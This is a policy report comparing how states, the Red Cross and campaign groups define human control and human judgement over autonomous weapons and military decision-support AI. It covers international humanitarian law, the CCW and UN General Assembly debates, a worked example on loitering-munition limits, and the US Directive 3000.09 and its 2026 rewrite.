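# Human-control, human-centred and people-centred approaches to military AI: what each requires and whether states share a meaning

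## The systems, the law and the forums

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed a trained person, such as reading drone video, planning supply runs or proposing targets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists uses in command, intelligence, logistics, training and autonomous drones. Governments, the Red Cross and the United Nations broadly agree that people must stay central as armies adopt this software. But they express this in at least four ways, and it is far from clear that all four require the same thing of an army. Whether the four match depends on which systems the speakers have in mind, what the law of war already requires, and the forum in which they are debating.

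### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. UN texts usually add the word "lethal", which gives the abbreviation LAWS. Israel's Harpy, a small drone, is an old and fairly simple example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it detects a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives into the transmitter and explodes. The crew choose the area and the class of target, but not the particular radar that the Harpy hits, which they may never have known was there. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that countries already build and use weapons that pick their own targets.

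A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who formally decide. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks objects that its algorithms classify as possible targets, and suggests weapons that could strike them. An officer approves or rejects the suggestion, and Maven does not fire the weapons itself.

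Rules written for autonomous weapons such as the Harpy may not cover Maven. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that describes an autonomous weapon as one that works without human intervention, and with Maven a human intervenes every time. But an officer might have two hundred suggestions to get through before morning, no way to see why the software marked a given lorry, and no second source to check it against. The approval would still count in law, but it would be unclear how much of the choice was the officer's, and a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not address that. An army that passes approved targets straight to a drone could also easily make the system autonomous by changing the software to remove the approval step.

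There is still a case for keeping decision support separate from autonomous weapons. Decision support covers a huge range of tools, most of them harmless, and diplomats who have spent more than ten years on autonomous weapons might do no better with a vaguer subject. For most of that time they kept to the narrower one. Persi Paoli and colleagues call autonomous weapons "an important yet narrow field of application", and *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) likewise treats them as a small subset of military AI.

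### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers the use of both kinds of system whatever states decide about AI. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose the means of attack that will harm civilians least, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Well before any attack, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

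Much of this wording goes back to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

With the Harpy, distinction is easier to satisfy than proportionality, because few air-defence radars belong to civilians. A radar signal does not show who is near the transmitter, so the crew must judge before launch whether civilians are likely to be near any radar in the area while the drone is in the air. That judgement is more reliable when the area is smaller and the flight shorter. This reasoning underlies a conclusion that government experts reached in Geneva in 2023. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises it as saying that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of an operation.

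The main legal issue with Maven is precautions. An officer who checks a target with the same software that proposed it has done little to verify it. But Persi Paoli and colleagues think AI in command systems could improve compliance with the law, for example by building detailed proportionality assessments into planning. A commander with a better estimate of how many people are in a building can more easily comply with the proportionality rule. The commander would still have to decide whether the expected deaths were excessive, and there is no agreed scale for weighing lives against military advantage.

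Legal review also has gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to share the results. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", the categories the 1977 protocol covers. If it is neither, the protocol does not require a review before an army puts it into service.

States agree that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, as the Geneva experts concluded in 2017. In a summary of the 2020 talks, their chair suggested, as a possible basis for consensus, that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". Beyond that, governments disagree. Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous technologies, while according to Jurist, a majority at the November 2026 conference in Geneva said that the laws of war "were not designed for automated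 targeting decisions".

### Where states argue

Of the three main forums, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has worked on autonomous weapons the longest. States adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols, which states join separately, contain the rules on particular weapons. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention. Of these, 121 have accepted the first protocol, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect; 111 have accepted the one on blinding lasers; and only 99 have accepted the fifth, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. A protocol on autonomous weapons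 would also bind only the states that chose to join it.

The parties took up the subject in 2013, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Digital Watch explains that any party may attend, as may non-parties, international organisations and non-governmental groups, so the group is not the small panel its name suggests.

Attendance is open, but decisions are by consensus, which in CCW practice means that one objecting state can stop a text. The group's 2020 talks ended without an agreed report on substance, and the chair issued a personal summary instead. The parties also meet every five years to review the convention. At the latest review conference, in November 2026, the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the expert group got two more years to work on an instrument whose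 legal force remains undecided. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had judged agreement on a negotiating mandate unlikely because of the consensus rule.

Whether the consensus rule is a defect depends on what a treaty is for. Løvold (2026) argues in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the rule turned broad support for new law into a "lowest-common-denominator outcome", and that states serious about regulation must now go elsewhere. The argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries with the largest arsenals in the negotiations. A treaty they refuse to join may shape opinion and their allies' policies, but it does not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

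The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so no single state can block a text, but its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, drew 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In it, states stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", without specifying that role. As Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) objects, they also did not launch negotiations and instead called on the CCW parties to finish their own work. In the CCW, a single state can block agreement. The Assembly could have opened treaty talks by majority vote,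 as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain as a whole rather than only in weapons. A follow-up passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 166 votes to 5 in November 2025, and a separate text on AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. When the Netherlands introduced the follow-up, it proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and, according to a United Nations transcript, said it did not presume "a fixed endpoint".

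The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are less formal still. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, with South Korea as co-host, and later summits were held in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Governments choose whether to endorse the closing document, without a vote, and endorsement creates no legal duty. This makes it easier to address a wide range of military uses, from intelligence analysis to logistics. More than 60 states endorsed the Seoul document. Romansky sees "a chasm" between high-level principles of this kind and their use in practice.

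Of the three forums, only the CCW is now working on a text that could become binding, and its mandate covers autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems such as Maven come up at the summits and in the Assembly's newer discussions, where states can currently produce only advice.

### Four formulas and four questions

Each forum favours its own wording. Human control means people's ability to set limits on a system, direct it and stop it. Stop Killer Robots, the Red Cross and many states ask for "meaningful" human control. Human judgement, the term the United States prefers, means a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful and justified. The Red Cross and the REAIM summits use "human-centred" or "human-centric" to mean organising military AI around human responsibility and the people affected by war. "People-centred" is the usual English translation of *yi ren wei ben*, a Chinese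 political phrase that Beijing applies to military AI.

An officer could not act on any of these formulas as written. Someone would first have to decide which humans the formula refers to, what they must do and at what stage, and who checks that they did it.

The humans a formula refers to may be the operator at the screen, the commander who sets the mission or the engineers who choose the training data. The commander has more say than the operator over what the weapon may attack, and the engineers may have more than either. A formula can also refer to people who never use the system, such as civilians living near the target. A rule that protects them may be quite different from one that keeps a soldier in charge.

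Human control might require people to approve every target. It might instead be enough for them to set limits on area, time and type of target in advance, or to watch and be ready to stop the attack. Requiring approval of every target rules out the Harpy, while requiring only limits set in advance allows it.

The Geneva experts agreed in 2019 that people can exercise responsibility "in various ways across the life-cycle" of a weapon. That is reasonable as engineering, since many decisions that shape an attack are made years before it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made the same point about procurement in a notice, published by UNODA, for a side event at the expert group's March 2026 session. During procurement, armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. But governments could accept the 2019 wording and still disagree about the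 stage at which people must be involved. One could argue that careful design makes up for an absent operator, while another could insist on someone watching the screen.

The state that owns a weapon usually checks the weapon and how it is used. Its lawyers review the weapon, its commanders supervise the use, and its investigators look into what went wrong. Courts may get involved after an unlawful attack. No international inspector has a right to see the interface, the logs or the legal review, and none of the four formulas creates such a right.

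In the expert group's 2019 report, states agreed that human judgement is essential but listed the "type and degree" of human-machine interaction among the matters needing more work.

The simplest version of the demand is that a human must be in control. Read literally, this changes nothing for Maven, because the officer with two hundred suggestions to clear before morning is a human and has the final say. For the Harpy, a defence ministry could meet the demand by testing the drone's library of radar signals and training the crews well, or by making a commander set the search area and flight time before each launch. It could also replace the Harpy with the Harop, a later model with a camera, whose operator can watch the target and break off the dive. Different people would exercise control in each case, over the signal library years before the explosion, the search area hours before it, or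 the dive seconds before it. Only the ministry that bought the drone is certain to check whether the demand has been met.

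## What "human control" requires in practice

"Meaningful human control" began as a reply to a British promise. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the 1977 protocol's provision on legal reviews, compared the promise with the ministry's own doctrine. The doctrine note, from 2011, described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the system assessed the legal principles properly. The doctrine therefore left room for attacks that no person had authorised, despite the minister's promise.

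Article 36 argued that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so if that were enough for control, every weapon would qualify. The group instead called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object, and what the weapon will do there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) wrote that meaningful control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

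What human control requires depends heavily on what counts as an "individual attack". A crew launches the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, but nobody initiates its dive, so a person starts the attack only if it begins at launch. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need a new assessment of target, context and effects. That standard probably permits a Harpy to search a small patch of desert for twenty minutes, but probably not to roam a province all afternoon. The group did not specify where the limit falls between these cases. It did observe that ship-mounted anti-missile guns already fire automatically, and that the argument for their legality depends on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it runs.

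Article 36 (2016) added predictable, reliable and transparent technology to the list, along with the potential for timely intervention. It conceded that naming these elements does not settle how much control is enough.

### Limits on the weapon, the setting and the supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is the most practical attempt to specify what human control requires. It drew on a workshop in Stockholm where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. For Boulanin and colleagues, the core problem is that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where. They define human control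 as whatever reduces that uncertainty or compensates for it.

Some measures limit the weapon itself. Designers or users can restrict the types of target, the area, the time it may search (the "loiter time") and the size and number of its munitions. They can also build in a fail-safe, such as a command to return or self-destruct if the weapon leaves its area. A narrow target profile is useful but not sufficient, because it consists of technical features such as heat, weight or radar emissions, while legal protection depends on what people are doing. For example, a tank crew who have surrendered are legally protected, but their tank gives off much the same heat as before.

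The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can stop being lawful targets after a weapon receives its instructions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon instructed to attack the bus while it was a lawful target could still destroy it later that day, when it was carrying civilians again.

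Other measures control the environment in which a weapon is used. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to keep out, and an army can fence a minefield and put up signs. Boulanin and colleagues point out that forces already take such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defences. These measures work much less well in towns, and the user must still weigh distinction, proportionality and precautions.

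The third kind of measure is supervision while the weapon runs. Boulanin and colleagues sort it by how much a person deliberates over a target. The person may find every target without the machine's help, choose from a list that the machine offers, approve a target that the machine has selected, or only hold a veto. They count choosing from a list or approving a target as remote control only if the person deliberates about that particular target. If the person approves the machine's calculation without doing so, they consider the system an autonomous weapon, one of those "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". By this test, Maven could become part of an autonomous weapon if an officer were too tired to check its suggestions.

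*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes "nominal human control", where an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy and the person lacks the time, understanding or ability to change what happens. The paper uses a NATO team's scale with six dimensions: freedom of choice, ability to alter the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree, and an operator can have much of one and little of another, such as an excellent view of the battlefield but only four seconds to act on it.

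Boulanin and colleagues found no combination of measures that suits every case, though they expected most cases to need all three kinds. They thought some live supervision would probably always be necessary when the targets are people, since a fighter can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Against objects, an army might do without it in narrow circumstances, if limits on the weapon and the setting give enough certainty. The crew of a ship under attack from many missiles has no time to consider each one, so stricter limits on the weapon or setting must compensate. Such limits are also needed for any weapon whose radio link an enemy can jam.

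They are firmer on timing, saying that decisions in design and procurement matter but cannot replace control measures at the point of use, where someone can judge a specific attack. Governments disagree about this. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records an online consultation of the Geneva expert group in May 2025 at which Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages a target. Human Rights Watch replied that control should come "at the time of attack, not long before", because the balance of civilian harm and military advantage can shift quickly. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Pakistan's delegate argued that compliance has to begin in development, because a system with bias left in at the design stage may discriminate however carefully a soldier uses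 it. Early and late control address different faults, since a commander in the field can do little about the training data.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A commander wants to destroy the military trucks that supply a front, and launches loitering munitions, drones that search for targets and dive into them, as the Harpy does. There are enough of them to strike every truck the software classifies as military. The area has 0.5 civilian trucks per square kilometre, and the software misidentifies 2% of the civilian trucks it detects as military.

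The expected number of wrong strikes is the density of civilian trucks times the area searched times the error rate. If the munitions search 100 square kilometres, they encounter 50 civilian trucks and wrongly engage one on average. If they search 4 square kilometres, they encounter two and wrongly engage 0.04 on average. If errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian truck falls from about 64% to about 4%, even though the software's error rate is the same. To use the smaller area effectively, the commander needs intelligence about where the military trucks are, because a small search area in the wrong place protects civilians but misses the targets.

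That sum includes only the trucks present at one moment. Suppose each civilian truck takes ten minutes to cross the small box. Twelve more will enter over an hour, so the munitions will encounter 14 in all, and the expected number of wrong strikes will rise to 0.28, seven times the original figure. Limiting the area is therefore much less effective if the operating time is not limited too.

A cap on engagements works differently. Suppose the large area also holds nine military trucks, which the software always recognises. Without a cap, the munitions destroy those nine and, on average, one civilian truck. If the commander allows only two strikes, and the munitions find their targets in random order, the expected number of wrong strikes drops to about 0.2, but the number of military trucks destroyed drops in proportion. If the intelligence was wrong and the area holds no military trucks, the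 cap only reduces the expected number of wrong strikes from 1 to 0.9. The cap helps most when the real error rate is higher than assumed. If the software misidentifies 40% of civilian trucks in local conditions, uncapped munitions would hit 20 of them on average, while the cap would limit the number hit to two.

The last measure is an abort link. Each munition sends video to an operator before it dives, and the operator has a few seconds to call off the strike. If the operator catches half of the errors, which experiments on supervisors may show to be optimistic, and the link works 80% of the time, the expected number of wrong strikes in the 4-square-kilometre box falls from 0.04 to 0.024. If the munitions also break off whenever they lose the link, the number falls to 0.016, but an enemy could then protect every truck by jamming the link. As Human Rights Watch said at the consultation that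 Varella describes, the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to intervene.

In this case, the size of the box has far more effect than the person watching the screen. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and a better operator, a longer warning or a busier road would narrow the gap. But it is a reason not to treat live supervision as the real form of control and everything else as a substitute.

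### Judgement and control

None of these figures shows whether the attack is lawful. The law sets no acceptable rate of mistaken strikes, so the commander must still decide. Several states at the May 2025 consultation used this difference between the figures and the commander's decision to separate judgement from control, two words that diplomats often use interchangeably. In this usage, judgement means deciding whether an attack would be lawful and sensible, and control means having the power to act on that decision.

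In Varella's account, Britain takes a similar view. It defines judgement as the ability to decide or form an objective opinion about what to do, including where, when and how to use the weapon, and control as the means of intervening and governing the weapon's effects. Mexico put judgement first, as a legal and ethical evaluation of the weapon and its expected use, and added that a person also needs control over the weapon's operation and effects.

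The hypothetical commander could have either one without the other. If the munitions have a fixed search area of 100 square kilometres, the commander may judge it too large but be unable to shrink it. The commander can then only decline to launch, which is a crude form of control. If the search area is adjustable but nobody has counted the civilian traffic, the commander can change the area but has no basis for choosing its size. An army that wants both has to buy munitions with an adjustable search area and pay for a count of civilian traffic.

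States that distinguish control from judgement draw the line in different places. For South Africa, control means direct engagement with the weapon during targeting, while judgement belongs to the higher level that authorises its use. Australia also gives judgement to commanders, but its idea of control includes design, testing and setting parameters, so most of the control could take place before the weapon is launched. Germany saw an element of judgement in control and separated the two less sharply. The United States denies that the law of war contains a duty of control, and treats control as one of several ways to comply with that law.

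### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have approached the same problem through the theory of moral responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help someone fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which soldiers and engineers act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

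They call the first one tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the explosion. The test is whether it would have responded correctly if the circumstances had been different. If children had been near the target, the system would have detected them and acted accordingly, and if there had been none, it would not have reported any.

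A system can do well in trials and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The software in the truck example could have a similar fault despite its 2% error rate. Its engineers may have trained it on pictures of military trucks on mud tracks and civilian trucks on tarmac. If a bridge collapsed and civilian drivers had to use the mud tracks, the error rate could rise to 40%.

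Besides improving the software, engineers can keep the system away from situations it handles badly, for example by giving self-driving cars lanes separate from cyclists and pedestrians. The exclusion zones and barriers that Boulanin and colleagues recommend do the same for weapons.

The other condition, tracing, works like the law's treatment of a drunk driver. The driver could not control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. For a weapon, at least one person involved in designing or using it must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does.

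One person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use, so the condition fails when these are split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a system is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system because they were not properly trained. Nobody meets the condition, even though every form has been signed. Adding another signature would not fix this, but training the commanders or having the programmers brief them could.

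This theory is less exact than the three sets of measures about what to do, but it better explains why control matters. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that control in the moral sense does not require closeness in time or space. But they also reject the view that commanders keep control simply by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, since a procedure cannot guarantee that the commander understands the machine. In 2018, they concluded that a weapon able to launch attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

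On their account, an attack can be under full human control and still be a crime, although some people use the phrase as a synonym for lawful conduct. For example, a commander might know that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers and use it anyway to win a battle. Both conditions for control are met, because the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it and is plainly to blame. A rule that required only human control would therefore permit the attack.

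### The charge of vagueness

According to the United Nations transcript, Australia told the expert group in 2025 that "meaningful human control" was "vague and subject to differing interpretations", and so of little help to a state trying to comply with the law. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) makes a similar criticism in her academic work and also applies it to the American formula of "appropriate human judgment". According to PRIO's summary (2025), she argues that such policies will stay "aspirational rather than actionable" until their drafters have a taxonomy of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement, where "targets" means the things the involvement is supposed to govern.

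The truck example shows why the purpose of human control has to be settled first. If the purpose is to avoid hitting civilian trucks, the commander should spend money on traffic data before hiring a second operator. If the purpose is to have someone to hold responsible, a named commander with proper training may be enough, and the abort link adds little. If the purpose is that no machine should ever decide to kill a driver, shrinking the box to 4 square kilometres does not help, because the software still selects the targets inside it. People who hold these three views can all sign a sentence about meaningful human control, but they would buy different weapons.

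Defenders of the term concede part of this. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that helped states talk to each other and avoid an old dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins, but they say it still needs content. So does the philosophical version, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system must track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, had to resolve a further ambiguity before designers could use it. At the May 2025 consultation, Article 36 called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that more specific rules must fill out. Nor does Article 36 insist on its own adjective, "meaningful". Its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) backs draft rules that use the phrase "appropriate human judgement and control".

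The United States argues that once the specific rules exist, the phrase "human control" is unnecessary and will only confuse people. South Korea shares the worry about confusion but would accept the phrase with a footnote or a single page explaining it. There is a reasonable case for keeping it. An army could set an area, a time limit and a cap, meet each requirement, and still give the weapon to a commander who doesn't know how it recognises a truck. A general duty of control would cover that failure, which a list of specific rules might miss. The law of war already contains open-ended terms, such as "excessive" in the rule on proportionality. But lawyers and courts have had decades to argue about what "excessive" means, while nobody has yet tried a commander for insufficient control.

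The charge of vagueness therefore seems right about the phrase alone, but much weaker when measures accompany it. Negotiators had drafted such measures by the end of 2025. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) keeps the limits on targets, duration and scope that the experts had recommended in 2023 and adds one on the number of engagements. Under the draft, states should also ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. These measures are almost the same as those in the truck example, although states continued to negotiate the wording.

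The draft gives no figure for any of these limits, so a commander who searches 100 square kilometres and one who searches four have both limited the geographical scope. A fixed maximum area would be hard to defend, since 100 square kilometres of open ocean may contain no civilian vessels. A limit on the expected number of wrong strikes would suit both deserts and cities better, but an outsider could apply it only with a count of the civilian traffic and the weapon's true error rate. The draft does not require states to disclose the error rate.

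## What "appropriate human judgment" requires: the United States formula

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out a procedure for examining how reliable an autonomous weapon is before a commander receives it, although the examiners all work for the Pentagon. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the original directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats in Geneva offer that phrase in place of "human control".

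The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase it never used. The 2023 revision did not add that requirement. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive to assure the news site NOTUS that "a human operator has always been in the loop", as reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

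### Which weapons need approval

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. In the 2023 text, one particular formation of enemy tanks is an example of a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, considered this the most significant clarification in the revision.

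In the truck example, a commander who picks one convoy and sends munitions after it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the munitions search a defined area for any military truck, they are autonomous, like the Harpy, because the commander has chosen only a class of target.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters service. An approved weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

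Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The 2012 version required people to be present with such a weapon to shut it down by hand. The revision removed that condition and added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, if they also fire only at objects. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the new exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Non-lethal systems such as jammers are also exempt when used against equipment.

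The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover Maven if Maven is not a weapon. If Maven is part of a weapon, that weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition allows software to find, cue and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects them. In either case, the three officials do not have to review it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026, argues that the department should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right.

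A weapon's category can also depend on how the department intends to use it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers those that the department does not intend to act autonomously in any mode. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Commanders are not allowed to switch such a weapon to autonomous use without the approval that the exemption let it skip, but this safeguard is a written rule, which is easier to change than hardware.

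### What the reviewers check

At the first review, officials examine a design and plans. They must verify that the weapon will let people exercise appropriate judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and things other than its targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. The weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or stop and prompt for more input.

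For the second review, testers must have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Its screens must be easy for trained operators to understand and clearly show how to turn functions on and off. Lawyers must have finished the full legal review. The department must also watch for later changes in the environment or the data, such as the collapsed bridge in the truck example, that could cause failures.

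Scharre concludes from the rule on time and area that the department cannot field a weapon without limits on both. This is a real restriction, but the limits depend on the commander's intentions. A search area of 100 square kilometres satisfies the rule if the commander intended an area of that size and the reviewers approved the weapon for that kind of use.

The revision also softened the standard of proof for testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. It newly defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive does require the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions. But it sets no comparable standard for the operator, such as a minimum time to consider a target,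 a maximum number of targets per operator or a list of facts the operator must have.

Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, calling it "not a major policy change". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into service. Both can be right, as the new text speeds approval by telling developers where to send an application, but also closes a gap that Scharre describes. Previously, nothing in the purchasing process required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review.

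The deputy secretary can waive the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and since 2023 has needed a request from only one of four officials to do so. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the loopholes kept from the 2012 directive. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Later practice is harder to judge. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

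### What "appropriate" leaves to commanders

The directive does not define "appropriate". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, explains that in the American view the right amount of judgement varies by system, by mission and even between functions of the same weapon. A defensive system under attack from drones may need less live human input than a loitering munition over a city. The article interprets the standard as requiring that people be able to intervene and override the system when necessary.

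The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons with an override but is not limited to them, so the three officials could approve a weapon without one. The closest the directive comes to a general requirement is repeating one of the department's AI principles, which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

The central rule is also about design, since it requires developers to build weapons that *allow* judgement. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war. A commander could therefore decide that choosing the search box the evening before is all the judgement an attack needs. Nothing in the directive contradicts that decision, as long as the weapon, targets and surroundings are those the reviewers approved.

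### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, issued an AI strategy built around speed, with seven leading projects for the year. Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force. The strategy did not amend Directive 3000.09.

In June President Trump ordered an update through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to revise the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations but keeps commanders accountable and requires testing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) said the update might radically change the American approach. The deadline passed on 3 September.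 The department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 directive is still the best guide to American policy.

Within weeks of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what would prevent a hurried revision from reducing testing or limiting commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who had by then left government, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to put the human role into law. A Senate defence bill would partly do so by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but, like the directive, it does not define the phrase.

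The reviewers may soon have much more work. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the department wants a new command for cheap, mass-produced uncrewed weapons to start work by October 2027. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that a congressional watchdog found that some AI weapons and projects already do not closely follow the department's own guidelines.

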